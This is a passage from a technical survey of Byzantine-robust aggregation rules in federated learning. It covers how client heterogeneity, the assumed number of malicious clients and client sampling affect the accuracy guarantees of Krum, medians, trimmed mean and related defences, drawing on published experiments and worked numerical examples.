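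That condition replaces the bound on $G$, and different scanners or patient groups could easily violate it. Reweighting also requires every client to have examples of every label, so it cannot help a clinic with no positive scans. Where positives are rare, the weights become large and add sampling noise. A clinic with 1% positive scans would have to multiply the loss on each positive scan by 30, and a batch of 100 scans would contain only one positive on average.

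## How the rules behave in experiments when client data differ strongly

The error bounds in the theorems grow as client data differ more, but they don't show how much accuracy a trained model loses. Experiments can measure this loss, and they show that it occurs even when every client is honest.

### Accuracy lost with no attacker

In the 2022 version of their paper, Karimireddy and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using only honest clients. They gave each digit about half as many images as the one before it, then sorted the images by digit and cut them into equal parts, one for each of 24 clients (the paper's main text gives 20). As a result, about twelve clients held only the most common digit, and about three held the seven rarest.

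| Rule | Similar data | Different data | Different data, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The test images were as unbalanced as the training images, which makes the losses in accuracy look smaller than they are. A model that recognised only the two most common digits would score about 75%, and one that recognised only the three most common would score about 87.5%. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore interpret scores below 90% as models that have learned only the top two or three digits. On a test with equal numbers of each digit, such a model would score 20% or 30%.

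The reason is visible in a simplified model that ignores the image and learns only how common each digit is. If the model predicts some digit with probability $p$, a client's gradient for the parameter controlling that digit is $p$ minus the digit's share of the client's data. Suppose one of the 24 clients holds only this digit and no other client has it. That client sends $p-1$ and the other 23 send $p$. The average is $p-\tfrac{1}{24}$, so training settles at the correct frequency of 1/24. Krum and both medians return $p$, as does the trimmed mean if it deletes at least one value at each end. Since $p$ is always positive, each round under these rules lowers the digit's probability until the model almost never predicts it.

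An honest client with a rare digit sends an update as far from the other clients' updates as a crude attacker's would be, and larger batches do not change that.

Centred clipping avoided the loss in this test. When every update lies within its limit, it returns exactly the plain mean, so its good score may be partly because the limit seldom took effect.

### What bucketing repairs

Bucketing averages the updates in random groups of $s$ before applying a robust rule. Suppose eleven of twenty honest clients send 1 and nine send −1. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median is 1. If the server first averages random pairs, many pairs contain one of each value and average to 0. The median of the ten averages is then 0 in about 98.5% of shuffles and 0.5 in the rest.

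Pairing clients does not help the model learn a digit that only one of 24 clients holds, because eleven of the twelve pairs still lack it. The accuracies in the table are consistent with this. Recognising the four most common digits would give about 94% accuracy, and recognising five would give 97%, so the models trained with Krum and the coordinate-wise median may still have missed about half of the digits.

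According to Karimireddy and colleagues, averaging inputs in groups of $s$ divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by $s$, but it can also multiply the malicious fraction by up to $s$. Their theorem therefore limits $s$ to the fraction that the rule tolerates divided by the actual malicious fraction, rounded down. Krum tolerates a malicious fraction below a quarter, so if a fifth of the clients are malicious, $s=1$ and no inputs are averaged.

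In 2023, Allouah and colleagues replaced the random groups with groups of similar updates in nearest-neighbour mixing.

### The cost of preparing for absent attackers

Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, prove that a rule's worst-case error when no client is malicious grows with the number of malicious clients the rule can tolerate.

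A robust rule can err even when every client is honest. In the earlier example, sixteen clients send 0 and four send 1, and a rule that tolerates four malicious clients must return 0. If all twenty are honest, the correct average is 0.2 and the variance is 0.16, so the squared error is 0.04, a quarter of the variance. With $n$ clients and a rule that tolerates $f$ malicious ones, the same construction gives a ratio of $f/(n-f)$.

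According to a summary on the website Deep Paper, Yang and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and distributed the classes very unevenly among the clients. No client was malicious. When they raised the number of malicious clients each rule was set to tolerate from 0 to 7, accuracy fell from about 89% to 40% with MultiKrum and to 10% with the trimmed mean, the same as random guessing.

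The simplified digit model suggests why the trimmed mean collapsed. If at most seven clients hold a class, their values for the corresponding parameter lie at one end of the sorted list, and the rule deletes them all. Nearest-neighbour mixing raised the trimmed mean's accuracy to about 86% when Yang and colleagues configured the mixing step for one malicious client, though this gives less protection than configuring it for seven.

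### Malicious clients that copy an honest one

Karimireddy and colleagues also designed an attack, called mimic, in which all malicious clients copy the update of one honest client. Every vector the server receives is then one that an honest client computed, so the server cannot detect the attack by testing vectors individually. The attack does harm because the copies give one client's data too much weight.

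The test used MNIST with 25 clients, five of them malicious. This time all digits were equally common, but the honest clients again held sorted data, so each digit belonged to roughly two of them. The five malicious copies brought one digit to about seven updates, while every other digit had about two. A plain mean therefore gave the copied digit about 28% of the weight and each other digit about 8%, which was enough for the model to learn the other digits.

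| Rule | Similar data | Different data | Different data, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

All these accuracies come from runs under attack, which were much shorter than the runs without an attacker, so they should be compared only with each other. The fall from 90.4% to 37.3% reflects both the attack and the loss that differing client data cause on their own. The experiment used buckets of two. At this malicious fraction, the theorem covers buckets of that size for the two medians but covers no averaging for Krum, so Krum's improvement with bucketing has no theoretical backing.

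Karimireddy and colleagues recorded which of twenty clients Krum selected when two or three of them (the paper gives both numbers) were malicious and trained on images with false labels. Without bucketing, Krum almost always selected a malicious client. The malicious clients could draw on the whole training set, while each honest client had images of only one or two digits, so the malicious updates were probably closer to one another, and to the centre, than the honest ones were.

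### One digit per client

In a 2023 experiment, Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest clients images of only one digit, then added between one and nine malicious clients. Every rule they tested failed once more than a quarter of all clients were malicious. The failures therefore began at four malicious clients (29% of the total), when honest clients were still a clear majority.

The formula $1/(2+B^2)$ gives a breakdown point of one quarter for $B^2=2$. The experiment refutes any claim that these rules work on such data whenever fewer than half of the clients are malicious. It does not confirm the formula, because these rules being weaker than the best possible one could also explain the result.

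The effect of $B$ is hard to isolate with real images because changing how the data are distributed also changes $G$. Ruan and colleagues therefore built an artificial problem with one parameter and only honest clients. When they increased $B^2$ while holding $G$ and the robustness coefficient κ fixed, the final error rose, as their bounds predict.

Karimireddy and colleagues estimated $B^2$ for networks of different widths trained with the geometric median. The estimate was lower for wider networks, which supports their view that large models can fit all clients' data at once, making honest clients' gradients more alike. A designer could therefore widen the network to reduce heterogeneity, but this would not prove a bound that holds for every setting of the model's parameters.

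### Label poisoning and the plain mean

The plain mean scored best or within a tenth of a point of the best in both tables, even under the mimic attack. It has no protection against a client that sends an enormous vector, but none of the malicious clients in these experiments sent one.

Peng, Li and Ling (2024), in *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks*, theoretically analyse label poisoning, a limited attack in which a malicious client changes the labels in its own data but otherwise follows the training procedure exactly. Their example is an organisation's email system in which some users mark spam as harmless to spoil a shared filter but cannot change the software that computes the update.

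This restriction limits the damage. In softmax regression, a standard linear classifier, the model's predicted probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so false labels can change a gradient only by a limited amount. Let $A$ be the largest possible distance between a poisoned gradient and the honest average, and let ξ be the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and that average. Let δ be the fraction of poisoned clients. After long training, the bounds on the squared honest gradient are

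$$10\,\rho^2\xi^2 \ \text{ for a robust rule}, \qquad 10\,\delta^2A^2 \ \text{ for the plain mean.}$$

Here ρ is similar to $\sqrt{\kappa}$, except that it multiplies the largest honest deviation instead of the standard deviation. No rule can have a ρ below the smaller of $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ and 1. If four of twenty clients are poisoned, then $\delta=0.2$ and ρ is at least 1/3. The table assumes a robust rule that attains this minimum.

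| Honest disagreement ξ | Attacker's limit A | Bound, robust rule | Bound, plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | none | 1.1 | none |

When honest clients are similar, a poisoned gradient stands out and the robust rule can largely ignore it. When they differ as much as the attacker can deviate, the robust rule cannot tell poisoned updates from honest ones, and discarding honest updates adds to its error. The plain mean keeps every honest update and gives each poisoned client only its ordinary weight. In the Byzantine model, which places no limit on the attacker, the plain mean's error is unbounded.

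Peng and colleagues show that for softmax regression on sufficiently heterogeneous data, $A$ is of the same order as ξ. They prove that the plain mean's error is then order-optimal, meaning that it is within a constant factor of the theoretical minimum. In their experiments, which poisoned up to 10% of the clients, the mean did better than robust rules. *Byzantine Failures Harm the Generalization of Robust Distributed Learning Algorithms* (2025) extends the comparison of attackers to performance on unseen data. It finds that under robust training, clients sending arbitrary vectors can do fundamentally more harm than clients that only poison their data.

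The ranking of the rules therefore depends on what malicious clients can do, which the server cannot learn by observing them while they behave moderately. A designer who chooses the plain mean on these grounds needs evidence that clients cannot alter the training software or the messages it sends, because a single client that can do so controls the average.

### Four airlines and Krum's minimum of five clients

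In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) study a system about the size of a small industrial consortium. Four clients, representing airlines, jointly train a model that predicts how long an engine will last and classifies its faults. Each client has data on 50 turbofan engines from a NASA simulation. Some clients see only compressor wear, and others also see fan wear. Even when all four clients were honest, plain averaging was hardly better than having each client train alone.

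The study compares plain averaging, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and Krum with an assumed maximum of one malicious client. Krum's original theorem requires $n \ge 2f+3$, or at least five clients when one is malicious. With four clients, the theorem covers only $f=0$, so it does not apply to the study's results for Krum under attack.

One of the attacks is a backdoor, in which chosen sensor values make the model overlook an approaching failure. It succeeded in 94.9% of cases against plain averaging, while accuracy on normal data did not change significantly. Krum reduced the success rate by about a factor of ten. Combining Krum with a separate output layer for each airline brought the rate down to 2.8% but slightly reduced accuracy. The convergence theorems would not guarantee such protection even with more clients, because they bound only the honest clients' loss.

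When two of the four clients colluded, the trimmed mean and the median failed as completely as plain averaging, and only Krum withstood the attack. The trimmed mean and the median failed together because, with four clients, both discard the highest and lowest values and average the middle two. If the honest clients send 1.0 and 1.2 and the colluders both send 5, both rules average 1.2 and 5 to get 3.1.

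Krum's success cannot be general either, since no rule has a guarantee when half of the clients are malicious. With $n=4$ and an assumed maximum of one malicious client, the original version of Krum scores each update by its distance to its nearest neighbour. In the example, the honest updates score 0.04 and the two fives score 0, so Krum selects 5. Two colluders can therefore control this version of Krum by sending identical vectors. If they send 5 and 6 instead, their updates score 1 each and Krum selects an honest update. Krum's success against the tested attack thus suggests that the colluders' updates were farther apart than the honest ones.

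Mitra and colleagues report that their findings also hold for other numbers of clients and for a harder dataset. But they warn that an attacker who poisons only a few critical layers of the network would probably get past their Krum filter.

### What a test can establish

If a model trained using Krum with 24 honest clients fails to recognize most of the digits, Krum is not harmless on such data. Tests can also refute a premise. If trusted clients' true gradients have a variance of 9 at a single model, the claim that $G^2=4$ bounds the variance at every model is false. A measured variance of 3 would not prove the claim, because the variance could exceed 4 at another model.

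A passed test is evidence only about the attacks it included. In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), the geometric median reached between 90.7% and 96.7% accuracy under five attacks, including mimic and label flipping, but only 9.2% under a sixth, bit flipping. Bit flipping is a simple attack. In the version that Karimireddy and colleagues use, a malicious client sends its gradient with the sign reversed.

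Attackers can also adapt their attacks after a defence has been tested. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* recalibrates two older attacks, designed for clients with similar data, to the larger variance of heterogeneous clients. This made them much more effective, and they often did more damage than attacks designed for heterogeneous clients. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) introduces an attack that lowered accuracy by a further 8 to 10% compared with the best existing attacks, and concludes that existing defences should not be regarded as secure.

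A designer can test a robust rule without choosing attacks by running a trial with trusted clients and no attacker. The designer trains one model with the plain mean and another with the robust rule, then compares them for each class and each client. In the first MNIST experiment, this comparison would have revealed the missing digits, which an overall accuracy of 80% or 90% largely hid.

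## The premise of a known maximum number of malicious clients

A trial with trusted clients can show how widely honest updates vary and how much a robust rule reduces accuracy, but not how many clients will be malicious in operation, because everyone in the trial is trusted. Noise and heterogeneity are properties of the honest clients' data, whereas the number of malicious clients, $f$, depends on who controls the clients and can change suddenly even if the data stay the same.

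This makes $f$ hard to estimate from averages. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking into each of twenty hospitals. If the break-ins are independent, the chance that the attacker compromises five or more hospitals is about 0.3%, so a rule that tolerates four looks safe. Now suppose twelve of the hospitals share a software supplier, and the attacker's only way in is a 5% chance of breaking into that supplier. The expected number of compromised hospitals falls from 1 to 0.6, but the chance of five or more rises to 5%, because the attacker gets either twelve hospitals or none. No rule could tolerate twelve, since that is more than half of the hospitals.

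Underestimating $f$ can also have worse consequences than underestimating $G$. If $G$ is twice as large as the designer assumed, the error floor is four times as high, but if $f$ is just one larger than assumed, there may be no bound on the error.

### Setting the assumed maximum too low

Chen and colleagues prove that a rule built to withstand $\hat f$ malicious clients can have an unlimited error when the true number is higher. Their example is the trimmed mean. Take twenty clients, four of them malicious, and a server that sets $\hat f = 3$. The sixteen honest clients all send 1 and the malicious clients all send some extreme value $M$. The server deletes three of the extreme values and three of the ones, then averages the remaining fourteen:

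$$\frac{13 + M}{14} .$$

The malicious clients can make the result −1 by sending −27, or a million by sending 13,999,987. The honest updates are identical, so their variance is zero, and an error bound of κ times that variance is also zero, however large κ is. If the server had deleted one more value at each end, it would have returned exactly 1.

The same mistake can ruin a training run. In the second example of Chen and colleagues, every honest client has the loss $\tfrac12 w^2$, so $G = 0$ and the best parameter is 0. In each round, the malicious clients send a value slightly more extreme than needed to outweigh the honest clients. With the numbers above, the parameter after round $t$ is at least $t/14$, a bound that passes 100 after 1,400 rounds and keeps growing.

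The theorem shows only that some rules fail in this way. With $\hat f = 3$ in the first example, Krum still returns 1. But the variant of Krum that discards only the $\hat f$ farthest vectors can fail with $\hat f = 2$. Suppose that the honest clients send 0, one malicious client sends 100 and the other three send 1,000. Every score now covers eighteen vectors, so the score of each zero includes the 100 and one of the thousands, which gives $100^2 + 1{,}000^2 = 1{,}010{,}000$. The score of the 100 is lower, at $16 \cdot 100^2 + 900^2 = 970{,}000$, so the rule selects it. Multiplying all four malicious values by ten makes the error ten times as large. The two medians have no $\hat f$ to set, but calculating their coefficient for two malicious clients out of twenty when there are four gives 5.1 instead of 7.1.

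Chen and colleagues also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with sixteen clients and the trimmed mean. The malicious clients sent random noise. The table gives the classifier's accuracy when the clients had very different data and when they had similar data.

| Assumed maximum | None malicious, different data | None malicious, similar data | Four malicious, different data | Four malicious, similar data |
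|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

Lowering $\hat f$ from 4 to 3 caused a drop of more than 40 points, though the attack was crude. With three values deleted at each end, noise gets through only where all four malicious values lie on the same side of the honest ones. If the noise is large compared with the honest values, this happens for about one parameter in eight, which was evidently enough to cause the drop.

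### Setting it too high

A designer might respond by choosing a large $\hat f$, but the lower bound of Yang and colleagues for runs without attackers already shows that this has a cost. Chen and colleagues extend that bound to any true number $f$ up to $\hat f$ and prove that the coefficient is at least

$$\kappa \ge \frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f} .$$

The proof again uses zeros and ones. When $\hat f = 8$ and twelve clients send 0 while eight send 1, the rule must return 0. If in fact only two clients are malicious, and both sent 0, the honest mean is 8/18, or 0.44, and the squared error is 0.8 times the honest variance.

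| Assumed maximum, n = 20 | Lower limit on κ if two are malicious | Proven κ of the trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 36 |

The last column uses the formula for $f = \hat f$, which a server has to use when $f$ is unknown. Chen and colleagues confirm that this coefficient remains valid when fewer than $\hat f$ clients are malicious. For Krum they also prove a smaller coefficient, $6(n-f)/(n-f-\hat f)$. At $\hat f = 8$, it is 10.8 for two malicious clients and 18 for eight. But a designer who could show that only two clients are malicious would set $\hat f = 2$ and claim a coefficient of 6.75.

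The lower limit carries over to training. For any rule that tolerates $\hat f$ malicious clients, there is a problem on which the squared honest gradient does not settle below $\hat f G^2/(n-f-\hat f)$. In Chen and colleagues' problem, the malicious clients follow the training procedure. Eight clients have their lowest loss at the parameter −1, and the rest have theirs at 0. With small enough steps the model settles at 0, although the best value for the eighteen honest clients is −0.44.

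In the CIFAR-10 experiment, raising $\hat f$ from 0 to 7 with no malicious clients lowered accuracy by 22 points when the clients' data were very different and by about 2 when they were similar. Overestimating the number of malicious clients is usually safer than underestimating it, but the loss of accuracy is acceptable only if honest clients' data are fairly similar.

### From the population to a single round

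When the server invites a random sample of clients, $f$ varies from round to round. Suppose that 10% of a large population is malicious, the server draws twenty clients a round, and the rule tolerates four malicious clients. The average sample contains two, but the binomial distribution gives a 4.3% chance of five or more. On average, about 43 rounds in 1,000 would exceed the tolerance, and the chance that none does is less than one in a billion billion. It is more likely than not that at least one of the first sixteen rounds exceeds it.

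A larger sample helps because its malicious share stays closer to 10%. In this table the rule always tolerates a fifth of the sample.

| Clients drawn | Tolerance | Chance of exceeding it in one round | Expected number in 1,000 rounds | Chance of at least one in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4.3% | 43 | almost 100% |
| 50 | 10 | 0.94% | 9 | 99.99% |
| 100 | 20 | 0.08% | 0.8 | 55% |
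| 200 | 40 | 0.0007% | 0.007 | 0.7% |

Small changes in the assumed tolerance can greatly change the calculated risk of failure. *FedVal* (2023) plots this risk for 30 clients a round, again with 10% malicious overall. The paper describes protection against a malicious share of up to 40%, or twelve clients, but counts any round with nine or more malicious clients as a failure. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance of at least one failure is 87% if the threshold for failure is nine malicious clients and 0.2% if it is thirteen.

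Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, turn this into a rule for choosing the sample size. Let $q$ be the malicious share of the population and $a = \hat f/n$ the share that the server tolerates in a round, with $q < a < \tfrac12$. All $T$ rounds stay within the tolerance with probability at least $p$ if

$$n \ge \frac{\ln\big(T/(1-p)\big)}{D(a,q)}, \qquad D(a,q) = a\ln\frac{a}{q} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-q} .$$

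$D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two shares are. For $q = 0.1$, $a = 0.2$, 1,000 rounds and $p = 0.99$, the formula gives 260 clients. The table shows that 200 would be enough, so the formula is conservative. If the formula gives more clients than exist, the server has to invite them all.

A server can sample fewer clients per round if it tolerates a larger share of malicious clients in the sample. For 150 clients, fifteen of them malicious, and 500 rounds, Allouah and colleagues calculate that sampling 26 clients a round with a tolerance of eleven is enough for $p = 0.99$. This reduces communication but weakens the guarantee. The trimmed mean's proven coefficient rises from 0.84, with all 150 clients and a tolerance of fifteen, to 62 with the smaller sample.

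If the server draws too few clients a round, no tolerance is safe. In an experiment on handwriting recognition, Allouah and colleagues made 30 of the 150 clients malicious and set the tolerance to half the sample. Training failed when the server drew fewer than 30 clients a round. Their formula gives a threshold of 57, which is consistent with this result because the formula is a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. Above a second, larger threshold, drawing more clients no longer improves the order of the error. With 1,000 clients, a fifth of them malicious, and 500 rounds, that threshold is a little under 200.

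The same paper supplies a convergence theorem for sampled clients that take several steps before they reply, a case that the theorem for full participation leaves out. If every round stays within the tolerance and the steps are small enough, the squared honest gradient has a floor of

$$165\,\kappa\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + 6G^2\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of local steps and σ² bounds the sampling noise. More local steps average out more noise. The theorem still starts from a known upper bound on the number of malicious clients in the population. Allouah and colleagues call this assumption standard and essential for tight guarantees.

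### How many clients could an attacker control?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that the research literature greatly exaggerates the share of malicious clients in real populations. It found attack papers that assume up to 25% of clients are compromised and defence papers that assume up to 50%. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million compromised phones.

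"Back to the Drawing Board" proposes much lower maximums for systems with thousands to billions of devices. An attacker who can only alter the data on a device might compromise 0.1% of clients. One who breaks into the software and sends arbitrary updates, as the Byzantine model allows, might compromise 0.01%. These figures come from two surveys and discussions with experts, not from counts of compromised clients. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google Research, so they know production systems but may also have an interest in the conclusion.

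They support this with an argument about cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each, rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) or build one. Buying enough phones to make up 0.01% of Gboard's installations would cost $2.5 million, and 25% would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker would also have to avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app, and people with those skills and that access could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's maker could reach a double-digit percentage, but would probably control the server as well, and no aggregation rule protects against a malicious server.

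The guarantee depends heavily on the share of malicious clients. For 50 clients a round, the next table gives the smallest tolerance that keeps the chance of exceeding it at least once in 1,000 rounds below 1%.

| Malicious share of the population | Tolerance needed | Proven κ of the trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2 | 0.27 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 0.44 |
| 1% | 6 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 16 | 10 |
| 20% | 23 | 233 |

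If the low estimates are right, robust rules have fairly good guarantees in large systems. Shejwalkar and colleagues claim that even the plain mean is highly robust at realistic shares of malicious clients. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with the mean fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when 0.1% of clients poisoned their data and to 82.9% when 0.01% sent arbitrary updates.

This claim depends on how Shejwalkar and colleagues measure accuracy. They record the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, so a model that an attack later destroys keeps its earlier score. With 50 clients a round and a share of 0.01%, only one round in 200 includes a compromised client, but a run of 1,000 rounds has less than a 1% chance of including none. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that under plain averaging, a single compromised client can prevent any further learning. Their evidence for robust rules is better. In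 a run of 5,000 rounds, arbitrary updates from 0.1% of clients did not reduce accuracy under MultiKrum or the trimmed mean.

The low estimates also assume that the operator keeps fake accounts out. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) focus on this condition in *Fake or Compromised?*. They divide the literature into work on compromised devices, usually under 1% of clients, and work on fake clients, usually over 10%. They accept that apps such as Gboard can exclude fakes on a large scale, but consider systems built on third-party software more exposed. Amir Houmansadr co-wrote both papers.

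They also describe a hybrid attacker, who compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data and uses its output to run many fake clients. To compare costs, they assume a hijacked device costs $1 and one in a hundred has the target app. A hundred compromised clients then cost $10,000, a hundred fake clients cost $100, and three compromised clients with 97 fakes cost $300. The test system had 1,000 clients, used the coordinate-wise median and learned to classify CIFAR-10 images. With a malicious share of 20%, fake clients created without any information about the honest data cut its best accuracy to 32.8%. One compromised client and 249 fakes cut it to 13.3%, nearly as low as the 10.6% with 200 compromised clients.

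The dollar figures depend on an assumed price, but the effect of population size does not. An attacker needs 111 fake clients to make up 10% of a system with 1,000 honest clients, and 111 million for a system with a billion. An estimate made for Gboard is therefore a poor guide to a start-up's app with open registration. Evidence from outside the updates, such as identity checks and device attestation, would be needed to tell which case applies.

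Even if the server knows the correct share of malicious clients in the whole population, the share among the clients it reaches can be higher. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that lost connections affect honest and compromised devices equally, but an attacker can keep its devices online all day. If 10% of clients are malicious and always available, while each honest client is available a fifth of the time, about 36% of the available clients are malicious.

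Percentages are of little help in a small consortium, where one malicious client among seven hospitals is already 14% of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it practically unlikely that an attacker would control such a client's updates, because banks and hospitals sign contracts and maintain their software professionally, and the attacker would have to keep access throughout training. In effect, this sets $f = 0$. The argument is reasonable for casual attackers, but it does not establish how many clients a determined attacker could control, and a shared supplier would weaken it.

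Many researchers still design for much larger shares. *DP2Guard* (2025), a scheme for industrial devices, assumes only that malicious clients make up no more than half of the participants, which is the mathematical limit rather than an estimate of how many clients attackers can control.

### Methods that need no stated maximum

Some methods promise to make the choice of $\hat f$ unnecessary. Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, estimate for each client the probability $\pi_k$ that it is honest. The server repeats two steps until the result stops changing:

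1. It computes the average of the updates, weighted by the current probabilities, and the weighted variance around that average.
2. It recalculates each probability from how well the client's update fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with that mean and variance.

The estimated number of malicious clients is $n - \sum_k \pi_k$, and it can differ from round to round. This suits attackers who behave honestly for a while and then strike. (The printed algorithm starts with every probability at 1, which its own formula never changes, so a working version has to start lower.)

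Karakulev and colleagues replace the stated maximum with two assumptions, that malicious clients are a minority and that honest updates gather around a single centre. They acknowledge that honest updates may not follow one common distribution when clients hold different data. They justify the Gaussian by its link to another rule, which finds the $n - f$ updates with the smallest variance and averages them. They prove that this rule has a coefficient of $4(1 + f/(n-2f))$, or 5.3 for four malicious clients out of twenty. However, the rule requires a known $f$, and the proof does not cover the version that estimates $f$.

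Karakulev and colleagues tested their method with twenty clients, of which four, eight or a varying number up to nine were malicious, and reported accuracy at least as good as that of other methods. In the harder case, they set the parameter that controls how alike the clients' data are to 0.5, whereas Chen and colleagues went down to 0.1. The tests therefore covered milder differences between clients than those that made the trimmed mean lose 22 points without an attacker. If two hospitals with unusual patients send updates far from the rest, the method is likely to give them a low probability of being honest.

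In list-decodable learning, the server computes a short list of candidate averages instead of a single one. At least one candidate is close to the honest average, and this can work even when most clients are malicious. If eight honest clients send values near 1, six malicious ones send values near 5 and another six send values near −3, the list could contain 1, 5 and −3. The required length of the list depends on a lower bound on the honest share, so the method still needs a limit on the malicious share (at least 40% honest means at most 60% malicious). It also needs limited variation among the honest updates, and some trusted information to pick the right candidate.

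Hybrid selection runs several rules, or one rule with several values of $\hat f$, and keeps the result that performs best. If the server judges performance on its own dataset, it replaces the assumption about the number of attackers with an assumption that this dataset represents the honest clients. Chen and colleagues point out that a server cannot always hold such data, since examples that resemble the clients' private ones raise the privacy concerns that federated learning is meant to avoid. Gaps in the data also affect the choice. If only four hospitals treat a rare disease and the server's test set contains no cases of it, a model that ignores those hospitals can score as well as one that learns from them.

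## What a server can verify from the updates it receives

Any method that estimates the number of malicious clients from their updates has to assume something about the honest ones, because the same updates can have different explanations. Suppose ten clients train a one-parameter model. Seven send 0 and three send 5.

| Who is malicious | f | Honest mean | Honest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three that sent 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
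| Nobody | 0 | 1.5 | 5.25 |
| Three of those that sent 0 | 3 | 2.14 | 6.12 |

In the first case, the honest clients agree perfectly. In the second, three honest clients have unusual data. In the third, the malicious clients have joined the larger group, so the ten updates together vary less than the honest updates alone. The server receives the same ten numbers each time, so it cannot determine which case is real by any calculation on them.

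Knowing either the honest variance or $f$ would tell the server something about the other. Suppose the server knew that the honest variance was at most 1 and that most clients were honest. Any honest majority that includes both values has a variance of at least 2.73, so the three clients that sent 5 would have to be malicious. Knowing that $f = 3$ is less informative, because the honest variance could still be as low as 0 or as high as 6.12. More rounds may not help, since malicious clients can follow the training procedure on invented data, as in the two-scenario proof of the breakdown point.

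Allouah and colleagues point out that an honest member of a peer-to-peer network can use its own update as a reliable reference, but a server has no update known to be honest.

Claims that a server can recognise attacks from the updates alone therefore deserve suspicion. Mishra (2025) claims in *Spectral Sentinel* that the eigenvalues of the honest gradients' covariance matrix follow the Marchenko–Pastur law however much the clients' data differ, and that attacks disturb this pattern. These eigenvalues describe how the variance divides among directions. The paper only sketches the proof, and there is a simple counterexample. If every honest client sends either $v$ or $-v$, all the variance lies in one direction, which does not fit the law.

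Mishra also gives a threshold, $\sigma^2 f^2 = 0.25$, where σ² bounds the variance of each coordinate. Above it, no method can tell attacks from honest differences without extra information such as trusted validation data. Multiplying every loss by ten would multiply σ² by 100 and could push a system over the threshold without making attacks harder to detect. The "data-dependent certificates" the paper advertises cannot be sounder than these two claims.

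### An upper limit on the honest variance

The server can do much more if someone has established by other means that at most $\hat f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious. It can then calculate an upper limit on the honest variance $V$ in the current round. It picks any point $c$, computes the squared distance from $c$ to every update, and averages the $n - \hat f$ largest of these distances. With $U(c)$ for the result, $g_i$ for the updates and $\bar g_\mathcal{H}$ for the honest average,

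$$V = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\lVert g_i-\bar g_\mathcal{H}\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\lVert g_i-c\rVert^2 \;\le\; U(c).$$

The first inequality holds because the mean of a set of vectors is the point with the smallest average squared distance to them. The second holds because there are at least $n-\hat f$ honest clients, and no set of that many or more distances can have a higher average than the $n-\hat f$ largest. The argument does not depend on which clients are honest or how their data are distributed.

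For the ten updates and $\hat f = 3$, the limit on the honest variance is 10.7 with $c = 0$, 6.54 with $c = 1.5$ and 6.12 with $c = 2.14$. The server can try many values of $c$ and keep the lowest limit, because the inequality holds for all of them at once. It cannot get below 6.12 here, because the honest variance may be that large.

The smallest variance among all groups of $n-\hat f$ clients gives the server a lower limit on the honest clients' variance, which can refute an assumption about heterogeneity. Suppose ten of twenty clients send 0, the other ten send 4, and $\hat f = 4$. Whichever four clients the server leaves out, the variance of the rest is at least 3.75. If the clients send full gradients, then $G^2 = 2$ and $\hat f = 4$ cannot both be correct. Malicious clients cannot fake such a refutation, because the lower limit never exceeds the true honest variance when at most $\hat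 f$ clients are malicious.

### From variance to the error of one round

If the aggregation rule has robustness coefficient $\kappa$ for $\hat f$ malicious clients, its squared error in the round is at most $\kappa V$, and therefore at most $\kappa\,U(c)$, which the server can calculate.

It can often do better without κ. If $R$ is the aggregate, then taking $c = R$ gives

$$\lVert R-\bar g_\mathcal{H}\rVert^2 + V = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\lVert g_i-R\rVert^2 \le U(R),$$

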